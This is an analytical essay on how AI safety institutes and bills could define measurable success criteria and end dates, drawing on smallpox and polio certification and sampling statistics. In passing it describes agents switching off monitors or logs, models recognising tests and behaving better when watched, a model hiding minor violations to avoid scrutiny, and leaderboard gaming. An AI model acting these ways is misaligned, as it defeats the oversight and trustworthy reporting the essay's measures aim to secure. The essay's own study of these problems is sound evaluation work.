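The institute's remit first changed substantially in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told it to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It made the change to sharpen the focus on security, not because anyone had found that developers had solved the problem of bias. This largely removed a duty in the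 founding paper before it was finished, and because the paper had never set a criterion for completing that duty, nobody could say how much was left undone.

One duty that was originally finite has since expanded. The founding paper made the institute the secretariat for a single report on the state of the science of AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The full report was published in January 2025, which completed that duty, but a second edition followed in February 2026. Regular editions are probably worth having because the field moves so fast, but they are a new standing duty that someone should have to justify.

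The institute has also depended on companies from the start. According to the paper, the institute's research and evaluations "will depend on access to frontier AI systems". AI companies had pledged priority access to the taskforce, but ministers promised only to seek the same for the institute. The institute had no legal power to demand models, so it could do little when American companies withheld new ones for 17 days in September 2026. If its duty had been to "test every leading model before release", it would have failed that month through no fault of its own. A fairer wording would require it to test every model it receives and publish a list of those it does not receive.

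In November 2026, after the institute's letter about the loss of human oversight, Andy Burnham's government proposed to widen the institute's work again. The standards document promised before the next G20 meeting is a finite task. The government has also offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other countries. This offer is open-ended, and nobody has said how much help is enough, who gets it first, or which existing work it would displace.

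Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked in October whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. The answer depends on which purpose is meant. Taylor credited the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents. That may be its most valuable service to ministers, but it is a diplomatic and industrial purpose as much as a safety one, and an institute could serve it very well even if AI systems kept causing surprises.

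### The American centre: 27 duties and one end date

The US government set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He directed it to work on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and establish voluntary agreements with companies. He could make these changes by announcement because, as in Britain, no statute defined the body's purpose.

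In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed establishing CAISI in statute. Section 102 of their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give it five purposes, 27 lettered duties and $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The section would expire three years after enactment.

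The five purposes mix outcomes with activities, and none has a measure attached. "Improve the security of the U.S. technology stack" is a vague outcome, while helping companies share information with the government is an activity.

The duties run from A to Z and then to AA. The table sorts ten of them by the method described above.

| Duty in the draft | Kind | What would finish it or bring it back |
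|---|---|---|
| B. Evaluate American and foreign AI systems | Standing | Every important new system brings the work back |
| C. Support efforts to ensure US leadership of international AI standards | A hope more than a duty | No final act; someone would have to define "leadership" |
| I. Establish "blue-teaming" capabilities (people who practise defending systems) | Finite, then standing | A trained team exists and has run an exercise; after that, running the team recurs |
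| L. Catalogue and test existing ways of measuring AI systems | Finite, then standing | A first catalogue with test results; new measures make it out of date |
| O. Hold meetings twice a year with agencies and companies | Standing | The calendar; anyone can count the meetings |
| Q. Provide a toolkit for handling cyber incidents that involve AI | Finite | Publication, unless new kinds of attack justify another edition |
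| R. Develop and curate a list of priority occupations for AI training | Finite, then standing | "Develop" ends with a list, but "curate" does not end |
| T. Examine weak points in the supply of chips and other hardware | Unclear | One study would finish it, if one study is what Congress wants |
| U. Examine how government could use AI against fraud | Finite | A report that agencies can act on |
| X. License and oversee private auditors of AI companies | Standing | Licences expire, and auditors need supervision as long as audits continue |

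Under this approach, about half of the 27 duties are plainly standing. Besides those in the table, they include advising the president, following trends in AI, and representing the United States in international forums. A handful could be finished within the first year.

A single end date suits neither kind of duty very well, because the toolkit should take less than three years and testing will still be needed after that. The date can be defended as a way to make Congress review the law, and a new law in a fast-moving field should probably get such a review. The draft's most disputed provision, which would override state laws on AI development, would also last three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Congress would therefore have to reconsider the whole bargain at about the same time, and states would be free to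 regulate again if it did nothing.

Even so, preparation would take up part of the three years. The commerce secretary would have 60 days to establish the centre and another three months to appoint its director, although the existing CAISI could presumably carry on in the meantime. The largest developers would have a year from enactment to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. That would leave about two years to learn whether the plans work, and Congress would need to start on any renewal well before those two years are up.

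The draft also doesn't name anyone to take over incident reports when the centre closes. Its one-sentence sunset clause would terminate the section that creates the centre, but a different section would require companies to report serious safety incidents to the centre's director. Receiving these reports is a very clear example of a residual duty, and the Civil Aeronautics Board's designers put a good deal of work into reassigning the Board's.

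#### Goals, if there are any

The draft contains something like a duty to define success. The director's annual report to Congress would have to include "a description of any goals, priorities, and metrics" used to guide and evaluate the centre's work. Because of the word "any", a director who had set no goals could comply by saying so, and one who had set some could still change them every year. This requirement would be better than none, and a determined congressional committee could make good use of it, but the centre would still choose its own measures and interpret the results.

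Outsiders would struggle to check the results of the centre's evaluations, because information from companies would be exempt from freedom of information requests and the centre could publish it only with the company's consent. These restrictions are reasonable, since companies would otherwise share less, but they would make evaluation, probably the most important duty on the list, one of the hardest for the public to judge. The twice-yearly meetings would be easy to count, so a centre under pressure to show results could easily end up emphasising them instead.

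The list also seems to have been assembled from older material. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the provisions on the centre come from an earlier bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. Some cross-references no longer match. For example, the director would have to consult other departments when carrying out evaluations "under paragraph (1)(C)", but evaluations are duty B, and duty C is leadership in standards. Drafters routinely fix such slips. They matter here only because an end condition has to attach to a particular duty, which is difficult if the text is unclear about which duty it means.

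### What became of the sunset

Congress later considered the centre and the rules for companies in separate bills, only one of which kept the end date.

The bill for the centre is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which Obernolte also sponsored. His rewrite for the House Science Committee, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (House Science Committee, 2026), has seven duties instead of 27 and a sunset after five years instead of three. It would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and it states that the director has no power to regulate. It drops the licensing of auditors but keeps the yearly report on "any goals, priorities, and metrics".

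The list of seven duties is mostly a tidier mandate, but the seventh is any other action that the director thinks necessary for the centre's activities. Those activities include supporting continued American leadership in AI, so the director could justify almost anything under the seventh duty. Such a clause is useful when the field changes, but it also makes it impossible to say that the list is complete.

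The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to its record, which lists no amendments concerning the sunset. Members added three subjects to the bill's list of work and removed none. The additions were standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their outputs, and trends in AI systems that carry out AI research themselves. The last is a reasonable response to what the leading companies now report.

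The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, compared with the $10 million at most that Congress provided for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say "exactly how much money is required" for the centre to do its job. No one can estimate the cost of the duties as written, because they call for evaluating an unspecified number of systems until further notice. An estimate would be possible if the bill specified, for example, testing 20 models a year to a stated depth.

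The dates also don't quite match. Fiscal year 2032 ends on 30 September 2032, so if Congress passed the bill before October 2027, the centre would reach its sunset while its funding was still authorized. An authorization only permits later spending, so the mismatch wouldn't automatically cause a problem. But to most legislators, a centre with a year of planned funding left will look like one they intended to renew.

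#### The bill without an end date

The rules for companies went into a second bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license private auditors. The bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no end date for the under secretary's office or for the override of state law.

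The regulator is the more powerful office but has the weaker end condition, which is hard to explain by the work itself. New models renew the need for testing as much as the need to supervise auditors. More likely, legislators find it more natural to set up a research centre on a trial basis than a regulator, especially when companies want settled rules.

It also got the thinner mandate. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the post. The bill gives the under secretary many tasks, some with firm deadlines. Writing the three sets of rules due within 180 days is a task that can be finished, while the yearly review of the rules on companies' safety plans is ongoing. But the bill sets no overall goal for the office.

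Two smaller provisions are much better drafted than anything that applies to the office. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days and a final one after at most 90. The secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding based on the facts at the time. Each order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the company met them or the risk had passed. The order would therefore have four things that few institutions have together: a purpose, an end date, a completion criterion written in advance, and someone outside the government with a strong interest in showing that the criterion has been met.

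The other provision determines which companies the law covers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the under secretary must consider every two years whether to raise that threshold. The office could not lower it, so officials could not use this power to bring more models under supervision. But if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law, and the office would have to ask Congress to act.

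Neither bill has advanced easily. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, pressed for a committee vote on the act in September and for new language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face break-in. In early September, LegiScan's tracking page for the bill, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no action since its referral to two committees on 23 July. Any bill that has not become law when the present Congress ends in January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

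The annual defence bill offers a quicker route, because Congress passes one almost every year and members attach other measures to it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which both Obernolte's draft and H.R. 9363 would amend to create the centre, was part of the defence act for 2021. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the 2027 bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. If the centre's statute passes this way, its sunset clause will be one line in a very long bill that members must vote for or against as a whole, and few of them will have debated whether five years is right.

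### The European AI Office and the international network

The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024, within one of its departments. The office differs from the British and American bodies because it enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. Under the act, the Commission can demand information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself and, from August 2026, fine companies that break the rules. An evaluator with these powers would have much less excuse for failing to test a model.

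Some of the office's early duties were finite. For example, the act required a code of practice for general-purpose models to be ready by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July, about ten weeks late. Anyone could see that the deadline had passed and when the job was done. Enforcement, by contrast, will last as long as companies sell these models in Europe.

The EU AI Act states broad outcomes, such as protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, but it doesn't say how to measure the AI Office's contribution to them or when the office's work would be finished. As adopted in 2024, the act requires the Commission to evaluate the office by 2 August 2028, including whether it has enough powers and whether to upgrade it and give it more resources. The reviewers could still conclude that the office should be smaller, or that national regulators could do part of its work. But the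 required questions are all about whether to strengthen the office, so the evaluation falls short of a sunset review.

The international network of institutes has the loosest mandate. Ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. They agreed to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. They set no outcome, measure or end condition for this work. In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

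Within eleven months, the British institute, the American one and the network that joins them had all dropped "safety" from their names. The changes could reflect a sensible narrowing to what such bodies can do well, or goal displacement driven by politics. A criterion for success written in 2023 would have helped show which. If the bodies had still been working towards it in 2026, the name changes would have been cosmetic.

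The network's members have run joint tests to check whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. A suitable finite duty for the network would be to agree on and publish a common method for one type of test. Its members could then decide whether the network still had work that ordinary scientific contact could not do.

### METR and Apollo Research

Independent evaluators write their own missions, so they could also set their own end conditions. METR has described its mission as developing scientific methods to assess catastrophic risks from AI systems that act on their own, and helping people make good decisions about developing them. Apollo Research, which began in London in 2023, set out to detect deception in AI systems. It is best known for its work on scheming, in which a system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The intended outcome of both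 missions is fewer disasters and better decisions, but neither includes a way to measure that outcome or a condition for ending the work.

Both groups also combine work that can be finished, developing a method, with work that continues, applying it to each new model. If Apollo produced a reliable test for scheming, and other groups could run it and get the same results, the development work would be complete and Apollo could hand the test to developers and regulators. The same is true of METR's measurements of what AI agents can do. It might be healthy for each group to say which kind of work is its real purpose. If that is inventing methods, the group should expect to hand them over. A group that exists to measure should expect to be judged on how much of the field it covers.

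Neither handover looks close. Models increasingly identify situations as possible tests, which makes a reliable test for scheming harder to build now than it seemed in 2023, and METR has to redesign its measurements as agents become too capable for them. An end condition would mostly help the two groups' donors, who otherwise have to decide each year whether to keep funding work with no stated end point. It would not force either group to stop early.

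If the FRONTIER Act became law, evaluators that chose to become licensed auditors would have a kind of end condition. The under secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding that the auditor was no longer independent of the AI industry, or that new technology had made its methods obsolete. An auditor would also lose its licence if models it had verified proved to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had ignored it. That exception is fair, since an auditor can't make a developer act on its advice.

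## Writing a success criterion that could turn out to be unmet

Once designers sort an institution's duties, each one needs a success criterion that the institution could fail to meet. "Make advanced AI safe" is too vague to be such a criterion, but designers can rewrite it step by step until the institution could fail to meet it.

### From a vague aim to a criterion

A usable criterion has six parts: the quantity to measure, the population to measure it in, a threshold, a period, the evidence that counts, and how much searching is needed before finding nothing is meaningful. People most often forget the last part. Without it, an institute that tested no models in 2028 could truthfully report that it had found no dangerous ones that year.

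The table adds these parts to the vague aim one at a time.

| Part added | How the aim now reads |
|---|---|
| None | Make advanced AI safe |
| Quantity | AI agents rarely get round the restrictions that people set for them |
| Population | Agents working inside five named companies rarely get round their restrictions |
| Threshold | Those agents get round a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs |
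| Period | They stay below that rate in both 2028 and 2029 |
| Evidence | Outside reviewers confirm the rate from a random sample of the companies' logs |
| Search effort | The reviewers also show that they can find violations planted in the logs |

An agent might get round a restriction by switching off a monitor or using a password that nobody gave it. The companies would fail to meet the last version of the criterion if reviewers found forty violations in a sample of 50,000 runs, whatever anyone thought of their efforts.

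The criterion is also much narrower than the original aim. It leaves out criminals who use AI to make weapons, for example, so an institute responsible for that threat would need another criterion. Some company safety teams have tried to define what solving the whole alignment problem would mean, but an institute doesn't need such a definition to judge whether it has fulfilled one duty.

Setting the threshold requires a judgment about harm, which statistics can't supply. If the five companies together ran a million agent tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow 100 violations daily. That might be tolerable if nearly all were trivial, but not if one in fifty disabled a safeguard. Whoever sets the number should write down the reasoning so a later reader can tell whether it still holds.

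### Smallpox: a criterion that people met

In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a policy of eradicating smallpox worldwide. Under its first working definition, in 1962, a country could consider the disease eradicated if it had no cases for three years after a satisfactory vaccination programme. Success therefore depended partly on the programme's own activity. In 1967 a WHO scientific group redefined eradication as the end of transmission, and an expert committee confirmed this in 1971. A country then needed at least two years without a known case, with surveillance active enough to find one.

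*The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in WHO's history of the campaign, explains how officials applied this rule. Some of the history's authors had helped run the campaign, but the chapter openly describes the campaign's mistakes.

The criterion worked partly because of the disease's biology. Nearly everyone who could pass on smallpox was visibly ill, the virus had no animal host, and it did not lie dormant and return. The absence of sick people was therefore good evidence that the virus had stopped spreading. WHO excluded laboratory stocks of the virus from the definition because nobody could have checked every freezer in the world.

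The 1967 group chose the two-year period without much discussion, and the chapter calls it arbitrary, but experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, searchers found outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after officials thought transmission had stopped, well short of two years. WHO's smallpox staff later came to think one year would be enough in countries with good surveillance, but they kept to two. An AI institute will also have to guess some of its numbers, and like WHO, it can guess cautiously and compare its guesses with what happens.

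#### How the searchers tested themselves

Much of the work went into ensuring that if searchers found no smallpox cases, there probably were none. Search teams usually tried to cover at least 20–25% of a country's population, and in the last countries to have smallpox they went from house to house. Other staff then checked the searchers' work by revisiting a random sample of up to 10% of the places each month.

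In western Africa, teams examined children's faces for pockmarks. Some older children had caught smallpox while it was still common, so if a team found no scars, its supervisors had reason to doubt its work. The age of the youngest scarred child also showed roughly when the disease had last spread.

In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed case of smallpox passed from one person to another. Nobody collected it. Searchers also asked villagers whether they had heard of the reward and how much it was, which showed whether earlier teams had been there. Laboratories tested more than 4,200 specimens in each of 1978 and 1979, up from 288 in 1974, and found no smallpox in any after October 1977.

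#### From countries to the world

WHO asked commissions of outside experts to visit the countries at greatest risk. A Brazilian health official chaired the first commission, for South America in 1973, and it examined the records superficially. WHO chose members more carefully for the Indonesian commission a year later. It recruited one from Australia and one from Malaysia, because any smallpox that Indonesia had missed was likely to spread to those countries. Both arrived doubting that the disease had gone.

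From then on, a commission could either be satisfied that the country was free of smallpox or list the specific measures that would satisfy it. A country that fell short therefore always knew what remained to be done.

The last natural case of smallpox appeared in Somalia on 26 October 1977. In August 1978 the disease broke out in Birmingham, England, where a university laboratory was working with the virus. The outbreak did not restart the two-year count, because the 1971 definition had excluded importations that health workers had identified and contained. Treating a laboratory escape as an importation took some judgment, but officials were extending an existing exception, and inventing one in 1978 would have looked like an excuse.

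By the end of 1979, international commissions had certified 63 of the 79 countries that needed special checks, and experts had assessed the other 16 through visits or detailed reports. Countries that didn't need special checks signed statements that they had been free of smallpox for two years. A Global Commission certified the last two countries on 9 December 1979, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980.

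### Polio: the same kind of rule and many missed dates

In 1988 WHO's member states resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. The certification rule resembles the one for smallpox. WHO can declare a region free of wild polio only after every country in it has gone at least three years in a row without transmission, with surveillance that meets an international standard (Abbasi, 2026, *Pakistan eyes polio-free status by 2029-30*).

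Polio is harder to detect than smallpox because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so health workers test sewage as well as counting patients. In 2025, Karachi had reported no cases by late October, but its sewage kept testing positive, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission* (2026). (The Commission is the independent group that will certify eradication.) A criterion based only on patients would have made Karachi appear free of polio.

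The programme also checks whether its searches would find polio cases. Some children become paralysed for reasons other than polio, so a working system should report at least one such case a year for every 100,000 children under 15. A district that reports none is probably not looking. Testing can also be interrupted, as it was when the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan closed in October 2025 and Afghan samples could no longer reach the laboratory in Islamabad that tested them. A lack of positive results from those weeks would have been very weak evidence that polio was absent.

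The campaign has missed date after date.

| Plan | What it promised |
|---|---|
| 1988 resolution | Eradication by 2000 |
| 2001–2005 plan | Certification by 2005 |
| 2004–2008 plan | Certification by 2008 |
| 2010–2012 plan | An end to transmission by the end of 2012 |
| 2013–2018 plan | Certification by 2018 |
| 2019–2023 plan | Certification by 2023 |
| 2022–2026 plan | Certification by 2026 |
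| 2024 extension | Certification for wild virus by the end of 2027 and for type 2 variant virus by the end of 2029 |

The variant virus comes from the weakened virus in oral vaccine, which can regain its ability to cause paralysis as it spreads among unvaccinated people. GPEI's *Sustaining a Polio-free World* (2025) notes that the programme added eliminating the variant to its strategy in 2022, which expanded its goal while the work was under way.

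The 2027 date that GPEI (2024) set can no longer be met. Pakistan had 74 cases in 2024, 31 in 2025 and 10 in 2026 by late November, so three clear years cannot end before late 2029. The Global Commission concluded in November 2025 that transmission was "highly unlikely" to stop by the end of 2026 and that certification could not come before 2029. A month later, GPEI's *Shaping the path to a polio free world and beyond* (2025) still gave 2027 as the date for eradicating wild virus. By January 2026, WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* described a softer target of stopping transmission in 2026, with certification to follow.

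### What a missed deadline shows

A missed deadline shows that a forecast was wrong, but it isn't enough reason on its own to end a campaign. The goal may still be achievable, and the people working on it may be doing good work. The smallpox campaign also missed its first deadline. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet official who proposed it, had promised eradication in five years. Between 1959 and 1966, the share of the world's people living where smallpox was endemic fell only from 59% to 31%, according to Origins, a history magazine. WHO's members approved a stronger programme by just two votes. It began in 1967 and stopped transmission within eleven years.

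Polio eradication has also made progress. Cases have fallen from an estimated 350,000 a year in 1988 to a few dozen, not counting those caused by the variant virus. Healio's *‘A great achievement’* (2019) reports that two of the three types of wild virus have been certified as eradicated, type 2 in 2015 and type 3 in 2019.

But after a long run of missed dates, people should trust the next date less and examine the plan more closely. The Global Commission did this when it reported that Pakistan's 2024 strategy had not succeeded and that the approach for 2026 needed to be more effective. Donors can't judge from the dates alone whether preventing the last few cases is worth the cost.

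The certification rule stayed in place through all of these missed deadlines. Nobody declared victory in 2005 because the remaining cases seemed few enough to ignore. An AI institute should likewise keep its criterion separate from its deadline. Missing the deadline would start a review of the plan, and everyone could still use the criterion to judge whether the job was done.

### How much a clean result proves

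A tester who finds no failures can conclude only that the failure rate is below some calculable bound. Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of runs and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5%, a tester who sees *n* clean runs can reject that value of *p* with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate the tester cannot reject. For large *n*, this rate is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

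This is known as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug regulators' use of it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the number of runs rises to about 46,000. If the testers see one failure, they can't discard it. The bound at 95% confidence becomes about 4.7/*n*, so they would need about 47,000 runs in total, with no second failure.

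The calculation assumes that the testers would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for such effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

Planted faults can be used to measure how thorough the testers are. Suppose colleagues hide 20 faults in a set of transcripts and the testers find all of them. If the testers' true detection rate were *d*, they would find all 20 with probability *d*²⁰. This falls to 5% when *d* is about 86%, so 86% is the lower bound at 95% confidence. (A two-sided interval gives 83%, so the criterion should specify which it means.) Testers who find all 20 might therefore still miss about one fault in seven. To show a detection rate of at least 95%, they would have to find 59 out of 59, or 92 out of 93.

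#### Putting numbers into the criterion

These formulas let us complete the criterion about agents inside companies. Reviewers who find 92 of 93 planted violations have shown that they catch at least 95% of violations like those. To show that the true violation rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 32,000 runs with no violation found, slightly more than the 30,000 perfect reviewers would need. Each bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the combined result is at least 90%. Both parts must be stricter to reach 95% overall.

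Requiring a sample with no violations could also keep an institution open unnecessarily. Suppose the agents break restrictions in only 1 in 100,000 runs, ten times better than required. A sample of 32,000 runs would still contain a detected violation about a quarter of the time, and the companies would fail. If the criterion instead used 50,000 runs and allowed one detected violation, passing would be equally strong evidence about the rate, but these agents would fail only about 8% of the time. Reviewing the extra runs costs money, but so does keeping an institute open for another two years because of one unlucky sample.

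Today's automated reviewers might not qualify. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations in AISI's evaluation, so it would very probably fail the planted test. People could read some of the logs, but reading 50,000 long transcripts would take a lot of time.

It is easy to mistake repeated runs for independent ones. Running ten prompts 3,000 times each gives 30,000 runs but covers only ten situations. Drawing runs at random from a year's logs largely avoids this problem, because the result describes that year's runs even if many of them were similar. It is much weaker evidence about the following year, when the companies will have new models. The logs also have to be complete, and they may not be, since one of the violations is switching off the log.

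Companies could check more than a sample, because they hold records of nearly all their agents' runs. *Missing data as data* points out that finding no cases in almost a whole population is much stronger evidence than finding none in a small part of it. If automated reviewers became good enough to pass the planted test, they could read all of these records.

### When a test isn't like real use

Both bounds apply only to situations like the ones the testers examined. A chatbot that handled 30,000 short questions without a failure might still fail on a job that lasts two days. Planted faults have the same limitation, because people can plant only the faults they have thought of. Reviewers might find every planted case of password theft and still miss an agent that slowly alters its own instructions.

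An AI model could behave better when it recognizes a test, a problem that inspectors checking for smallpox did not have. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether six models distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones internally. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each model's internal activity. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for every model picked the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is evidence that the models represent the difference, but it doesn't show that they act on it.

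*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarizes several other studies that looked at behaviour. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that models can often tell when someone is testing them. In the same year, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its internal activity during a test, and it behaved as it would have with real users. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that saying they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. The danger therefore varies from model to model. But at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

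Making tests look less like tests may not solve the problem for long. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that smaller models rely more on format to recognize a test, while larger ones infer it from the context. Inventing a realistic company with years of plausible files is much harder for an evaluator than changing the layout of a question.

If a model can recognize tests, the rule of three could be useless, and more clean tests would only make people more confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose a model breaks a restriction in 1 in 100 real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it recognized every test, the rule would put its failure rate below 3 in a million after a million clean runs, when the real rate is more than 3,000 times higher.

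Testers could count only the runs in which the model showed no sign of suspecting a test. GPT-6.2 Astra suspected a test in 85% of runs in AISI's evaluation. At that rate, only 4,500 of 30,000 clean runs would count, and the bound would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,500. Even that bound would be too low if the model sometimes suspects a test without showing it.

This is the main reason the criterion above uses records of real work. If reviewers read the logs afterwards, the agent has no test to recognize while it works. However, an agent that knows about the reviews might behave well in all its logged work and misbehave only where there are no logs. Records of real work also don't exist before a model's first use, so tests before release will still matter. An institute could set a limit in advance on how often a model may suspect a test before the result stops counting as evidence of safety.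 It should apply the same limit to every model.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them to control the economy. Goodhart's law now refers to the broader idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to improve it directly.

The smallpox campaign met this problem in India. Officials treated a reported case as a sign that the local health officer had vaccinated carelessly, and could punish him with a transfer. Some officers responded by hiding cases, so the count fell even though the disease had not declined. Rewards for reporting helped to fix this by showing that the government wanted to hear about cases. Junior staff who wanted the money also bypassed officers who kept quiet.

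AI developers have similar reasons to improve their scores. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. It ranked second. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and the public could not download it. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. The votes were real, but customers could learn little from the high rank about the model they would get.

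If a safety criterion relied on one published test, a company could train its model on similar examples until it passed, without improving the model's behaviour elsewhere. The institute can make this less likely by keeping some tests secret and changing them often. It can also compare test results with a measure that developers can't easily train for, such as violations recorded in logs of real use. If test scores improve for two years but violations don't fall, the institute should stop relying on the test.

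#### When everyone gets full marks

Tests also stop being useful when too many models do well on them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied this in 60 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models). It calls benchmarks saturated when they can no longer reliably separate the best models. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Keeping the test questions private made little difference, probably because models still become more capable even when they can't memorize the answers.

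Suppose an institute uses a test of laboratory knowledge to show that a model is too weak to help someone make a weapon. Once every leading model gets nearly full marks, the test can't support that claim about any of them, and the institute needs a harder test or a different argument. Full marks on a test of good behaviour are harder to interpret, because the models may have become safer or may have learned which answers score well. For both kinds of test, the institute should write into the criterion beforehand what score will lead it to retire the test and who will choose the replacement. It should also run the old and new tests side by side for a while, because otherwise it could change the standard for success just by changing tests.

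### Outputs, proxies and outcomes

Whoever writes a criterion has to decide how closely it should measure the real goal. Outputs are the easiest for an institution to count and control, but they can look good while the problem continues. In 2025, indicators of the quality of Pakistan's polio vaccination campaigns improved overall, but the virus still turned up in sewage in all four main provinces.

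People want good outcomes, but for the worst AI dangers, outcomes alone are a poor measure of success. If five years pass without a catastrophe, and each year carried the same independent risk, the yearly risk could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Getting that bound down to 1% would take about three centuries without a catastrophe, which is too long to wait. A quiet period is also ambiguous, because a danger that people prevented can later look like a false alarm.

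Most criteria will therefore need a proxy, something measurable that should change along with the outcome. Violations in agents' logs are a proxy for loss of control, on the assumption that serious failures come after many minor ones. That assumption could be wrong, because a model that secretly planned to escape might avoid minor violations so that nobody looked closely. Whoever writes the criterion should state the assumption and name an observation that would refute it, such as a serious incident at a company whose logs had shown few violations.

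A proxy's name is weak evidence of what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) collected 56 benchmarks and compared how they ranked the same models. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should produce similar rankings, and those rankings should differ from those of a benchmark that measures something else. Before making these comparisons, the researchers dropped four benchmarks because they were saturated and another four because their rankings seemed to depend on question formatting. An institute could run the same check on its safety tests before attaching thresholds to them. If two deception tests identify different models as deceptive, at least one of the tests is measuring something else.

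A reasonable approach is to use an outcome when it is common enough to count and a proxy when it isn't, with an output as the minimum to show that the work took place. For an institute that tests models before release, the outcome could be the number of serious faults that its tests miss and users later find. The proxy could be the share of planted faults that its testers catch, and the output would be the share of submitted models that it tests. The institute would not have met its criterion if users kept finding serious faults that it had missed, even if it had tested every model and caught every planted fault.

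## Goals and endings of safety teams inside AI companies

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a safety team called Superalignment and gave it four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment", which means getting AI much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Few safety teams inside companies have had such a definite deadline, but OpenAI closed this one after ten months.

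### What Superalignment set out to do

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) starts from the problem that people could not reliably judge the answers of a system much smarter than they are. Developers trained chatbots to produce answers that people rated highly, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones.

Sutskever and Leike planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as capable as a human one, and use it to solve the rest of the problem of aligning such a system, according to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would need a way to train this researcher on tasks that people struggle to judge. It would then search the model's behaviour and inner workings for problems. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught the worst of them.

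The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), used a stand-in for the future problem. A model at the level of GPT-2 played the human supervisor, and the much stronger GPT-4 learned from its often mistaken answers. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models this training closed:

(student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best possible score − supervisor's score)

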